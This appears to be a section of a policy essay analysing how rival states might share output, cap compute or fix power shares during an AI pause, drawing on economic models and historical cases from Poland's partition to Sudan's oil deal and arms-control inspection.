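A state that always ends the year with a fraction s of combined output keeps only s of each extra unit it produces. Suppose a state that invests I produces 2√I, and each unit of investment costs 1. If it kept everything, it would invest 1 and produce 2, leaving a surplus of 1. If it keeps only s, it maximises 2s√I − I, so it invests s² and produces 2s. When two states share equally, s is 1/2, so each invests a quarter as much and produces half as much as it would if it kept everything.

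Unequal shares don't raise combined output. A state with a 75 per cent share produces 1.5 and one with a 25 per cent share produces 0.5, so together they still produce 2, instead of the 4 they would produce without sharing. Adding more states doesn't change the total, because their shares always add up to one, so ten states sharing everything would produce only as much as one state that shares nothing.

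The loss depends on how quickly the returns to investment diminish. Equal sharing would cut output by only a fifth if output rose with I^0.25 instead of the square root of I, but by seven-eighths if it rose with I^0.75. An economy in which machines build more machines is probably closer to the I^0.75 case, because it does not run short of workers as it grows.

The economist Bengt Holmström found a similar problem inside firms. His *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that when people produce something together and can observe only their total output, no rule that divides all of it among them leads everyone to make the efficient effort. Border's notes on the theorem, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), explain why. To deter one member from slacking, the rule must cut that member's pay by the full value of the lost output. Since nobody knows who slacked, it must cut everyone's pay by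 that much. A team of two would have to lose two units of pay for each unit of lost output, which is impossible if the rule always pays out exactly what the team makes.

A better-designed formula would not solve this. Iwata's *Team production and constant share* shows that a team can achieve with constant shares anything it could achieve with any other rule that pays out all its income. Under any such rule, the two identical states can reach a joint surplus of at most 1.5, instead of 2.

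The theorem does allow full investment if the team is willing to throw output away. For example, both states would invest fully if each received 1.9 when combined output reached 4 and nothing when it fell short. In a firm, an outside owner can keep whatever the workers forfeit. Two great powers have no such owner, and after a shortfall they would rather divide what they had made than destroy it.

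If inspectors could see how much each state invested, the states could do better by sharing costs as well as output. A state that paid half the cost of its investments and kept half the return would again invest 1. But each state would be tempted to exaggerate its costs.

Unlike a sharing rule, a cap lets a state keep everything it makes below the limit, so its incentive to invest weakens only once it reaches the limit. Capping each state at half its preferred output would reduce its surplus by a quarter, the same as equal sharing.

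### When a weaker state would rather fight

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) shows how weak incentives to invest could lead to war without any treaty. In the model, a "hegemon" controls a weaker "challenger's" access to resources and markets. Once the challenger has invested, the hegemon can use tariffs or sanctions to take part of the proceeds. The challenger's only protection is the threat of war. If its chance of winning is p, it expects to keep a fraction p of each extra unit it makes, so it invests as if it had agreed to a fixed share of p. This is the same hold-up problem that discouraged a foreign partner from paying for a data centre, but it affects a whole economy.

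War would remove the problem, because the winner would control the economy and invest efficiently. In the two-period version of the model, peace therefore holds only if

δ × (W − P) ≤ (1 + δ) × c

Here W is the surplus the economy would produce next period after a war, P is the surplus it would produce under peace, and c is the two sides' combined cost of war per period. As before, δ is the value of the next period relative to this one.

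Suppose the challenger has a 0.25 chance of winning, δ is 0.9 and the production function is the same as above. The surplus then falls from 1 to 0.44 under peace, so war follows if c is below about 0.27. If c is 0.2, the two states' combined payoff is 1.02 from war and 0.89 from peace, so no division of the output could satisfy both.

| Challenger's chance of winning | Surplus under peace | War follows if c is below |
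|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The danger of war is greatest when the challenger is weakest. A weak state is less likely to win, but it also gets less from peace, and because it invests little, the two sides lose more of what they could have had. Even a challenger whose chance of winning was about to rise from 0.10 to 0.25 would have no acceptable deal if c were 0.2. In Fearon's and Powell's models, such a state would wait. Monteiro and Debs argue that waiting makes sense only if peace will be tolerable in the meantime.

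A fixed-share treaty could make the waste worse. Suppose two states with equally productive economies pooled their output and split it 75 to 25. The weaker state would have the same incentive as the challenger, and the stronger one would also invest less because it would give up a quarter of its extra output. The loss of joint surplus would rise from 0.56 to 0.63, and a war that ended the arrangement would be worthwhile if c were below about 0.30. The states could amend the treaty instead of fighting, but letting each side keep what it produced would bring back the shifts in power the treaty was meant to prevent.

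Nuclear weapons limit this danger, as they limit the danger of preventive war. In the two-period example, a value of c above 0.47 would prevent war even if peace wasted the challenger's entire surplus. The model also assumes that the winner takes over a working economy, which is unlikely after a nuclear exchange.

### Why the hegemon holds its rival down

A hegemon may restrict a challenger's trade to keep it weak as well as to take its income. Monteiro and Debs model this by letting economic growth increase the challenger's military power. The hegemon must then choose between a small economy it can exploit heavily and a larger one that can resist. With the square-root production function, it prefers to keep the challenger weak only if the challenger's chance of winning is already above 0.5. Below that, the hegemon would gain more from the extra output than it would lose from the challenger's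 greater bargaining power. A strong state may therefore have little to fear from a very weak one's growth, although it still cannot promise not to take the proceeds.

Peace is more likely if the two states expect to deal with each other indefinitely. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, explains that the threat of losing future cooperation can keep a hegemon from taking more than its share, unless growth also increases military power. If it does, the hegemon can use economic pressure to improve its odds in a war, and patient states can keep an efficient peace only if this advantage is worth no more than c. If sanctions could reduce the challenger's chance of winning by 0.3 and the efficient surplus is 1 per period, c must be at least 0.3.

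Under a successful fixed-share rule, the challenger could grow richer without becoming more likely to win a war, so the hegemon would have no military reason to hold it back. This would remove one cause of economic war, but the rule would also add another by weakening the incentive to invest.

### Germany and Japan in 1941

Monteiro and Debs apply their theory to Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 and Germany's declaration of war four days later. Both countries were much weaker than the United States but catching up with it. Japan's economy grew from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, and Germany's from 31 per cent in 1929 to 43 per cent in 1938. A theory in which only declining states attack cannot easily explain why Japan and Germany did not wait.

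Japan is the stronger case. It had few raw materials and bought much of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Washington responded with a complete oil embargo. Japan could then accept economic decline or fight a far stronger country for control of other supplies. Lehmann (2009) finds that the embargo was intentional and that American policy had helped to create Japan's dependence on American oil. This is consistent with a hegemon deliberately exploiting its position.

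But the United States was responding to Japan's conquests, not only to its growth. Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) calls Japanese aggression in East Asia the root cause of the war. To get the oil embargo lifted, Japan would have had to withdraw from both Indochina and China. Monteiro and Debs would answer that Japan wanted an empire partly because it could not rely on American goodwill. This is plausible, but it means the embargo was as much a result of Japan's attempt to escape dependence as a cause of it.

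The German case is weaker. Germany relied heavily on American loans in the 1920s, and its economy collapsed after they stopped. Monteiro and Debs argue that this experience, followed by President Roosevelt's threats of economic isolation, convinced Hitler that the United States would never let Germany grow freely. But the loans stopped because American credit tightened and the stock market crashed, not because the US government wanted to hold Germany back. By December 1941, Germany was also at war with Britain and the Soviet Union, and the United States was arming both. Monteiro and Debs do not claim that economic motives alone explain either decision.

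Other scholars interpret these events as preventive war. Copeland (2011), in *A Tragic Choice*, emphasises Japan's preventive motives, and Record notes that Japanese leaders thought their position would worsen with time. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, explain how a country could lose military power while its economy grows. As it industrialises, it may need more imported raw materials. If its rival can blockade it, it may become less able to fight even as its economy catches up, which would give it the usual reason to attack before its position gets worse.

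Whether a fixed power share could have reassured Japan depends on which interpretation is right. If Japan feared decline, a rule that preserved its ability to fight might have reassured it. The rule would have had to count access to oil, since a measure based on output would have shown Japan rising when it was becoming more vulnerable. If Japan was fighting to escape a hold-up problem, fixing its power at a quarter of America's would have made its weakness permanent, and Japan would have needed a guarantee of supplies instead.

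The historical record does not settle the matter. Both motives could have been present, since an embargo reduces both a country's income and its military strength. The cases are also few and selective. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a discussion of Copeland's later book on trade and war, Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland studies only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, which leaves out rivals who stayed at peace. The same objection applies to Monteiro and Debs, who examine two decisions for war in detail but cover peaceful cases, such as America's rise in the late nineteenth century, only briefly. Fordham adds that assassinations and other pressures had helped bring uncompromising leaders to power in Japan, and that different leaders might have chosen differently.

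### Is slower growth a loss?

A pause is meant to slow growth, as Plan A's permits do. If both governments believe faster growth is too dangerous, the output they give up is not worth fighting for, because the winner of a war would have to give it up too.

Suppose the states agree that no state can safely produce more than 1 unit, half of what it would otherwise choose. The most surplus a state could safely have is then 0.75, which equal sharing already provides, so the rule would waste nothing. In the hegemon and challenger example, the threshold for c would fall from 0.27 to 0.15.

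This reply works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks the risks are exaggerated will count all the output lost to the rule as a real loss, and expect to escape the rule by winning a war. A strict share would also discourage harmless investment, such as building hospitals, as well as the dangerous investment a pause is meant to prevent. And if the safe limit rose during a pause lasting centuries, so would the output lost to the sharing rule.

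### Paying a fixed amount

States could reduce the waste by fixing the size of each transfer in advance. Suppose a state must hand over half its output. It produces 1, pays 0.5, and has 0.25 left after investment costs. If it instead owes a fixed 0.5, it keeps all of any extra output, so it invests fully and produces 2. The recipient still gets 0.5, and the payer has 0.5 left after investment costs.

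However, a payment fixed in advance cannot correct for unexpected growth. In the earlier example, a transfer of 25 units kept two states equal when one grew to 250 and the other to 200. If the faster state reached 280 and still paid only 25, it would end the year with 53 per cent of combined capacity. Keeping the states equal would require a transfer of 40. Because the faster state keeps the extra 15, it also has a stronger incentive to invest.

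Revising the payment every few years would stop such gains from accumulating, but a state that expected a revision would have a reason to produce less, since high output now would mean higher payments later. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, finds the same problem when an empire taxes its subjects. A fixed sum would not discourage production, but the empire cannot commit to not raising it if its subjects turn out to be richer than it thought.

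Coe uses this argument to explain the American War of Independence. After Britain defeated France in the Seven Years' War, the colonists needed British protection less, while Britain needed money to pay for its empire. The new taxes were small, but the colonists worried more about the principle behind them, especially after the Declaratory Act of 1766 closely copied an earlier law subordinating Ireland to the British Parliament. In Coe's model, war becomes likely when taxation causes producers to shift a lot of effort into things the stronger side cannot take, which for the colonists included smuggling. Under a growth-sharing treaty, states might similarly work on secret algorithms instead of power plants that a rival could count and claim.

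States could compromise by fixing transfers for several years and adjusting them only if power shares moved outside an agreed range. They would keep most of the return on small improvements, and large shifts would still trigger a correction. A state's incentive to improve would weaken again as it neared the edge of the range.

### Binding the stronger state

Monteiro and Debs think institutions can reduce the danger by giving a strong state more to lose if it singles out a weaker one. Their main example is the World Trade Organization, which sets common trade rules for its members. In 2018 they expected economic relations between the United States and China to continue to promote peace, partly because China was a member and partly because nuclear war would be so destructive. American controls on chip exports show that membership does not guarantee access to everything an economy needs.

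An institution can also make the problem worse if it helps strong states coordinate to exclude others, as Monteiro and Debs acknowledge. This is a particular risk for a cap on compute. If an agreement placed every chip factory under joint licensing, whoever controlled the licences would have power similar to America's control over Japan's oil supply in 1941. An unrelated dispute, such as one over territory, could then threaten a country's whole economy. The threat would be less urgent than it was in 1941, because a country uses up its oil but can keep using its existing chips for years after a supplier cuts off new ones.

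Monteiro and Debs find that it is harder to put economic pressure on a state that has a large economic sphere of its own. The parties could therefore let each state keep enough chip factories and energy supplies to survive an embargo. But the same factories would make it easier for a state to leave the agreement and exceed the cap.

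## What happened when rivals shared territory, offices or oil revenue?

No rivals have ever fixed their shares of everything that decides wars, so the historical evidence comes from narrower agreements. Eighteenth-century monarchs matched each other's gains in territory, a practice known as compensation. Lebanon's religious communities divided the seats in parliament by a fixed ratio, and the two sides in Sudan's civil war split the revenue from southern oil. Political scientists have also compared dozens of civil-war settlements to see whether those that share power last longer.

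### Equal gains at Poland's expense

The best-known example of compensation is the first partition of Poland, in 1772. Russia had been at war with the Ottoman Empire since 1768, and by the end of 1769 its armies had taken Moldavia and Wallachia, near Austria's eastern border. Chadefaux explains that Austria worried less about the conquests than about their long-run effect on its relative power. In July 1771 Austria promised to support the Ottomans by negotiation or by war, in return for money and land.

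Frederick the Great of Prussia, who was Russia's ally, wanted to avoid a wider war. He proposed that Prussia, Russia and Austria instead take land from Poland, which was in a civil war and mostly under Russian occupation. Russia gave up its claims to Moldavia and Wallachia, Austria abandoned the Turks, and the three powers signed treaties of partition in the summer of 1772.

In February and March of that year, their rulers had promised "perfectly equal" gains, according to Sorel's *The Eastern Question in the Eighteenth Century*, a diplomatic history based largely on their correspondence. By Sorel's figures, the shares they took were very unequal.

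| Power | New subjects | Main gains |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2,600,000 | Galicia, including the city of Lemberg and the royal salt mines |
| Russia | 1,600,000 | Land along the Dvina and Dnieper rivers |
| Prussia | 600,000 | Polish Prussia, except the cities of Danzig and Thorn |

The Russian minister Panin had warned that the shares could not be equal in area, fertility, population and "political value" all at once. He objected to Austria's claim to the salt mines, which were the Polish king's only secure income. Emperor Joseph II sent Austrian troops to occupy the mines before anyone could stop him, and Austria kept them.

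Prussia gained the fewest people, but Frederick was delighted. In his memoirs, excerpted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland, 1772, 1793, 1795*, he explains that the new land joined Pomerania to East Prussia and gave him control of the Vistula, which carried all of Poland's trade.

Even equal gains would have changed the states' shares of power, because they preserve only the absolute gaps between states. If a state of 5 million people and a state of 20 million each gain 1 million, the first grows by 20 per cent and the second by 5 per cent.

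The principle of equality also gave each power an excuse to take more. The treaty ran part of Austria's new frontier along a river called the Podorze, but Podorze was a small town and no river had that name. Austria first chose a nearby river instead, then another farther east, and occupied the land in between. Frederick responded that Austria had broken the principle of equality, and moved his own boundary markers to take in about 200 more villages.

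### What the partition prevented

It is uncertain whether the partition prevented a war. The historian Herbert Kaplan, whom Chadefaux cites, thought that Austria would inevitably have fought Russia if Russia had kept pressing its advantage. But Frederick wrote in February 1772 that he did not expect the Austrian chancellor, Kaunitz, to fight for his schemes. Frederick later wrote to Voltaire that the partition had been the only way to avoid a general war, although Sorel warns that he wrote these letters with the public in mind.

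The partition settled the quarrel over Moldavia and Wallachia, but the Austrian ruler, Maria Theresa, wrote that she had agreed to it partly because she faced the prospect of war with both Russia and Prussia. Some of this danger came from the plan itself, because Russia and Prussia had promised in January 1772 to support each other against Austria if it resisted.

Poland lost about a third of its territory in the settlement. To get the Polish parliament's consent, the three courts threatened to use force, and Panin proposed that each contribute at least 150,000 crowns to a bribery fund. A Saxon envoy reported in 1771 that Prussia had already taken nearly 7,000 young women from the areas it occupied to marry them off in Pomerania.

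Panin had insisted that the rest of Poland survive as a buffer between the three powers, but two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, destroyed it. The historian Jerzy Lukowski notes that there was then no Polish state for 120 years.

Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, argues that the partition left none of the three powers satisfied. Each wanted to dominate its neighbours, and a balance resulted mainly because none could sustain a long war. Catherine the Great of Russia expressed the same attitude in 1794 when she remarked that whoever gains nothing loses. If Sofka is right, compensation only let these states postpone their conflicts while there was still land to divide, and did not make them content with a constant share.

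The 1772 partition of Poland also differs from Chadefaux's model, in which a rising state reassures its rival by giving up some of its own strength. Russia gave up claims to land it had conquered from the Turks, but the rest of the adjustment came from Polish land. Great powers under a fixed-share rule might also be tempted to correct an imbalance by dividing the minerals, energy or chip factories of weaker countries.

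### Do civil-war settlements that share power last longer?

Civil wars offer many more cases than the diplomacy of the eighteenth century. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examine the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They record whether each settlement shared or divided power in four areas:

- political power, for example through guaranteed seats in government
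- territory, usually through regional autonomy
- military power, by merging the two armies or letting each side keep its own
- economic resources, such as land or oil revenue

They then compare how long peace held, using survival analysis, a statistical method for studying durations. Settlements that covered more of the four areas tended to last longer. Their later book, *Crafting Peace*, reaches a similar conclusion from all the negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1999.

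Nearly every settlement in the sample had some power sharing, so this evidence compares settlements with more of it to settlements with less. The result also depends on how power sharing is defined. Under a stricter definition, James Fearon and David Laitin found only nine cases of it after civil wars since 1945. The measure also counts the areas in which power is shared, so a settlement scores the same whether it gives the weaker side a tenth of the army or half of it. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether the shares have to be equal or constant.

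Carrying out an agreement may also matter more than signing it. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell look at 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties carried out these terms in full. One explanation is that leaders who make the sacrifices the terms require show a real willingness to compromise. But the causation could also run the other way, since an army that expects the war to resume is unlikely to finish merging with its enemy. The sample is also small. If the 16 agreements fell into two groups of eight, one more failure would raise a group's failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

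The political scientist Barbara Walter puts more weight on outside help. In a 1997 study of civil wars since 1940, she found that peace talks always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed if none did. She attributes this to a commitment problem. To end a civil war, at least one side normally has to disarm and live under a shared government, which leaves it defenceless if the other side cheats. Her book *Committing to Peace* (2002), which covers 72 civil wars, finds that guaranteed shares of power help too.

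### Easier conflicts and fuller settlements

All these studies face the difficulty that enemies already close to peace may find it easier to agree on a detailed settlement, and their peace might have lasted without one.

Suppose half of all conflicts are easy to settle and half are hard. Fighting resumes after 20 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones, whatever the parties sign. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the easy conflicts end in a full power-sharing deal, but only 20 per cent of the hard ones do. Fighting would then resume after 28 per cent of the conflicts with full deals and 52 per cent of the rest. Power sharing would appear to cut the risk almost in half, even though it had no effect.

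Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) find in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* that how a war ends influences whether a country adopts power sharing, and that power sharing does not prevent the conflict from recurring.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction. If governments share power mainly with the groups most likely to rebel, a simple comparison will make power sharing look less effective than it is. Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig make this argument in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), and find that including ethnic groups in government does reduce conflict. Hoddie acknowledges the critics in *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (2014) but still finds the evidence favourable on the whole. Power sharing probably helps in some conflicts, but these studies do not establish how much.

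### Lebanon's six seats to five

In Lebanon's last official census, in 1932, Christians made up slightly more than half of the population. When the country became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed to give Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, who for this purpose included the Druze. The first parliament under this rule had 30 Christian and 25 Muslim members. By an unwritten agreement, the president was always a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim.

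The ratio stayed the same while the population changed. Muslims, especially the Shia, had higher birth rates, and many Christians emigrated. By 1975 most observers believed that Muslims were a clear majority, and some estimates put Christians at about 40 per cent of the population, but Christians still held 54 of the 99 seats. Nobody knew the exact mismatch because successive governments avoided a new census. Christian leaders had good reason to fear the result, since it would have strengthened the case for changing the ratio.

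The rule fixed each community's share of offices, but not its share of the population, money and weapons that would matter in a fight. This resembled the situation that Carroll and Kenkel found most dangerous between states, in which the side with the fewest benefits has the most power. Muslim and left-wing parties demanded reform in the 1970s, while many Maronites thought the existing system protected them from becoming a permanent minority. The terms that Maronites could expect from a new bargain got worse each year.

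The war that began in April 1975 had other causes. Armed Palestinian groups had made Lebanon their main base after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Maronite parties wanted the army to restrain them, whereas many Muslim parties supported them. The fighting began with clashes between Maronite militiamen and Palestinians in Beirut, and Syria and Israel later intervened. Economic grievances were also deep, particularly among the Shia in the poor south. The drift in population made the political system harder to defend and reform, but it probably would not have caused a war on this scale by itself.

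In February 1976 the Lebanese president, with Syrian backing, proposed equal numbers of Christian and Muslim seats in parliament, but the war continued. In October 1989, after it had killed about 150,000 people, surviving members of parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed to the same equal division and to move much of the president's power to the cabinet. Fighting went on for another year, until Syrian troops defeated a Christian general who had rejected the accord.

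The equal split was again a fixed share, but this time it was not presented as matching the population. Recent estimates suggest that Christians are about a third of Lebanon's people, so their share of seats exceeds their population share by about 17 percentage points. In 1975 the difference was about 15 points. Lebanon has had serious violence since 1990 but no return to full civil war, so a mismatch of this size can persist without one, at least in a country exhausted by the last war. Syrian troops also stayed until 2005, and the Shia movement Hezbollah kept its weapons, so the distribution of seats is a poor guide to who holds military power.

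What happened to the census is the most worrying part of this history for a fixed-share rule. A group that benefits from an old measurement has a reason to prevent a new one, and that reason gets stronger as the old figures become less accurate. A pause agreement would need to schedule new measurements before anyone knew who would lose from them.

### Splitting the oil in Sudan

Sudan's peace agreement of January 2005 ended a war of more than twenty years between the government in Khartoum and rebels in the south. Most of the country's oil was in the south, but the pipelines ran north to refineries and a port on the Red Sea. The agreement reserved at least 2 per cent of the revenue from southern wells for the states that produced the oil, and Khartoum and a new southern government shared the rest equally. The south kept its own army and could vote on independence after six years, so it did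 not have to rely on trust alone.

The equal split applied only to oil from southern wells, so its value depended on where the border lay and how much oil the wells produced. The parties disputed both. The border ran near several of the main oilfields. Khartoum managed the contracts, the sales and most of the records, and told the south how much it was owed.

In 2009 the campaign group Global Witness compared the Sudanese government's production figures with those published by the Chinese oil company that was the main operator. The company reported more oil from the same fields, with discrepancies of 9 to 26 per cent. The figures roughly agreed for only one set of fields, which lay entirely in the north, where Khartoum did not have to share the revenue. This pattern is suspicious but does not prove that Khartoum was cheating, because companies and governments may measure oil at different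 stages, for instance before or after removing water. The south had no independent audit that could settle the question.

Even modest underreporting would make the shares unequal. If the south produces 100 barrels and Khartoum reports them all, each government receives the value of 49 barrels. If Khartoum reports 90 and keeps the other 10, the south receives the value of 44.1 and Khartoum 54.1. The formula still splits the reported oil equally, but Khartoum gets 23 per cent more than the south. A growth-sharing rule would face the same risk on a much larger scale because it would depend on each state's figures for its whole economy.

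The deal still kept the peace until the vote, despite some serious clashes. In January 2011 almost 99 per cent of southern voters chose independence, and South Sudan became a state that July. The revenue split then expired with nothing to replace it. South Sudan took about three-quarters of the oil, while Sudan kept the only pipelines.

Sudan and South Sudan could not agree on a price for using Sudan's pipelines. Sudan asked for as much as $36 a barrel, while South Sudan offered about $1. Sudan began to seize oil as payment, and in January 2012 South Sudan stopped production, even though oil provided about 98 per cent of its government's revenue. In April South Sudanese troops occupied Heglig, an important oilfield on the Sudanese side, for about ten days. The two governments reached a deal on fees in September, and oil began to flow again in 2013.

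This was a hold-up problem like those that affect jointly owned plants. Each government controlled something the other needed, which gave both a reason to settle, but each also hoped the other would run out of money first. The approaching end of the revenue split had made matters worse, because Khartoum had less and less future cooperation to lose by cheating. A pause with a known end date would create the same temptation in its last years, especially if the parties had not agreed on what would come next.

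### Great powers with no outside guarantor

Outsiders helped hold the Lebanese and Sudanese agreements together. Syria imposed the Taif accord by force, and Sudan had about 10,000 United Nations peacekeepers as well as American, British and Norwegian mediators. No country could do this for the United States and China. If Walter is right that most civil-war settlements work because outsiders enforce them, their success is weak evidence that an agreement between great powers would work.

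Great powers may also have less need for a guarantor. The parties to a civil war have to disarm or merge their armies, but states under a fixed-share rule would keep their own forces. A nuclear-armed state that discovered cheating could still defend itself, as long as the cheating had not given its rival a decisive strategic advantage. South Sudan had some of the same protection because it had its own army.

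The disputes over measurement would carry over almost unchanged. A mediator can help with them, but they arise from the shares themselves, as when Austria and Prussia argued about villages or the government in Khartoum reported too few barrels of oil. They could be worse between great powers, because data centres and algorithms are harder to value than farmland or oil.

The most encouraging precedent for states without a guarantor is the settlement of 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars. In *The 19th-Century International System*, Schroeder (1986) argues that it changed how the great powers treated one another. In the eighteenth century they had regularly tried to partition each other. After 1815 they used a network of treaties to guarantee each other's existence, status and vital interests, and soon included defeated France. They met at conferences to settle disputes. They also protected the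 smaller states that served as buffers between them, such as neutral Belgium, whereas the powers that partitioned Poland had destroyed the buffer between them.

Schroeder finds 1,858,000 battlefield deaths in European wars between 1715 and 1792, and 635,000 between 1815 and 1914. After allowing for population and the number of years, the earlier rate was seven or eight times as high. Including the wars of 1792 to 1815 would make the contrast larger. Schroeder warns that the figures are unreliable and that weapons, tactics and medical care also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the treaties.

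This system did not fix anyone's share of power. In uniting Germany in 1871, Prussia rose within a decade from the weakest of the five great powers to the strongest on the continent, and the others soon accepted the result. Great powers can therefore sometimes tolerate a large shift in power if they believe their own survival and status are safe. But Schroeder thinks accepting German unification without any joint control over it was in many ways a fatal error. By 1914 the guarantees had weakened, and German leaders had begun to fear that Russia would overtake Germany.

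## What would inspectors have to see, and what would inspection expose?

Rivals would have to agree on how much each of them had before they could cap, share or fix anything. The rules need different measurements, some much harder to make than others.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|
| Cap | How many chips, robots or power plants each state has |
| Growth sharing | Each state's output and income, and how fast they are growing |
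| Joint ownership | What each shared plant makes, who controls it, and whether similar plants exist elsewhere |
| Fixed power shares | Everything that affects who would win a war |

A cap on hardware is the easiest to check, because inspectors only have to count chips, not determine what they are for or what they are worth. A cap on capability is harder to check, because inspectors must also test what AI systems can do.

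Growth sharing covers whole economies, so inspectors must put a value on everything from power plants to software. Each state also has a reason to understate its growth, as the government in Khartoum had with its oil. In the earlier example, two equal states grew to 250 and 200 units, and the faster one owed 25. If it reported only 240, it would owe 20, saving half of the amount it hid.

Joint ownership leaves fewer sites to inspect, but a yearly count is not enough because the host can change what a plant makes or who guards it within days. If the partners' engineers monitor a shared plant, as in the 1946 atomic plan, it may be easier to inspect than a national economy, so the order in the table is only rough.

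A fixed-share rule requires all of this information and more. Inspectors would have to assess weapons, algorithms, training and how well these work together, and then estimate the odds of victory from them.

### One error or a steady drift

Suppose two states agree to hold 100 units each, but one really has 110. Its share is 52 per cent instead of 50, and it stays at 52 if both then grow at the same rate.

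Suppose the initial count is right, but one state's holdings grow by an undetected extra 5 per cent a year. Its share reaches 52 per cent after two years, 62 per cent after ten and 73 per cent after twenty. A small error in measuring growth is therefore much more dangerous than a larger error in the initial count.

Inspectors who can measure holdings only to within 10 per cent would not notice this drift in any single year. If they recounted everything, they would eventually notice it, because after ten years one state would have 63 per cent more than the other. But they would miss it if they just added each year's reported growth to the old total.

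Even a recent count would miss growth from sources that nobody counts, such as better algorithms. This is a serious problem for a long pause, because the parties can tolerate only a small total shift in power shares.

### When a rival can see the build-up

Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states can avoid many preventive wars if they can see what their rivals are building. Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that their argument starts from the view that dangerous shifts in power almost always come from a decision to arm, not from uneven economic growth. Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military, and Washington did not consider them security threats. Iran is not catching up with the American economy, yet a nuclear weapon would suddenly make it much safer from invasion.

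Weapons programmes take time, so a stronger state that can see one under way can attack before the weapons are ready. The weaker state knows this and does not start the programme, which leaves the stronger state no reason to attack. A preventive war over arming therefore requires uncertainty, because a state will arm only if it has some hope of finishing before its rival finds out.

Uncertainty can also lead to an attack on a state that has done nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and will attack if the chance is above 10 per cent. Inspectors search and find nothing. If such a search finds a real programme half the time, the government's estimate falls only to 11 per cent, so it attacks. If such a search finds one three-quarters of the time, the estimate falls to 6 per cent and the government does not attack.

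Debs and Monteiro apply this reasoning to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Kocher reports that the political scientist David Lake objected that the Bush administration was not uncertain, because everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. This is a problem for any inspection scheme, because a government that is already certain will learn nothing from an empty search.

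The argument also applies less to growth than to arming. Kocher found the argument reassuring about China, because a navy large enough to challenge the United States worldwide would take decades to build and be easy to see. AI might shift power by a large amount much faster, and through ordinary civilian investment. The United States could watch every new Chinese data centre open and still be unable to deter the next one, since few governments would believe a threat of war over another country's economic growth. Inspection can expose secret arming, but countries still need a sharing rule or a cap to deal with a rise in power that is already visible.

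### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals often refuse to let inspectors in, even if visibility could prevent war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also reveal what an attacker needs to know.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can attack it or build up its own forces. Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two states together over time. A war now would leave the inspecting state with 7 and the other with 2, wasting 1. If the second state finished a new weapon, it could secure 8. Each round of secret work costs it 0.1 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing the weapon, and both states value the next round at 0.9 of this one. The temptation to cheat for one round is:

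0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 2) − 0.1 = 0.44

The inspecting state can offer at most 1 in return for compliance, which is the amount a war would waste. The other state loses this reward if inspectors catch it working on the weapon or if it reveals the finished weapon. It will therefore comply only if inspectors have at least a 43 per cent chance of catching each round of work that leaves the weapon unfinished. If each round had a 15 per cent chance of finishing the weapon, inspectors would need at least a 75 per cent chance of catching each unsuccessful round.

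But inspectors could learn too much. If their discoveries raised the value of war to the inspecting state from 7 to more than about 7.5, no division of the gains could both keep that state from attacking and keep the other from closing its sites. With the quicker weapon, the limit is about 7.2. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires closer inspection and makes inspection more dangerous.

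If inspections could reveal compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspections can also reveal information that makes the inspected state less secure. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off between transparency and security has obstructed arms control in three very different settings.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both kept the weapons programmes secret and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sensitive sites, but senior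 American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Debs and Monteiro thought that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because the Iraq Survey Group settled the question after the invasion at a modest cost. They think thorough inspection was possible but too dangerous for Saddam to accept. However, the Survey Group had the access of an occupying power, which is far more than any government would grant voluntarily.

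Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because states could quickly convert civilian aircraft factories and call up conscripts. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain refused them because some of its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

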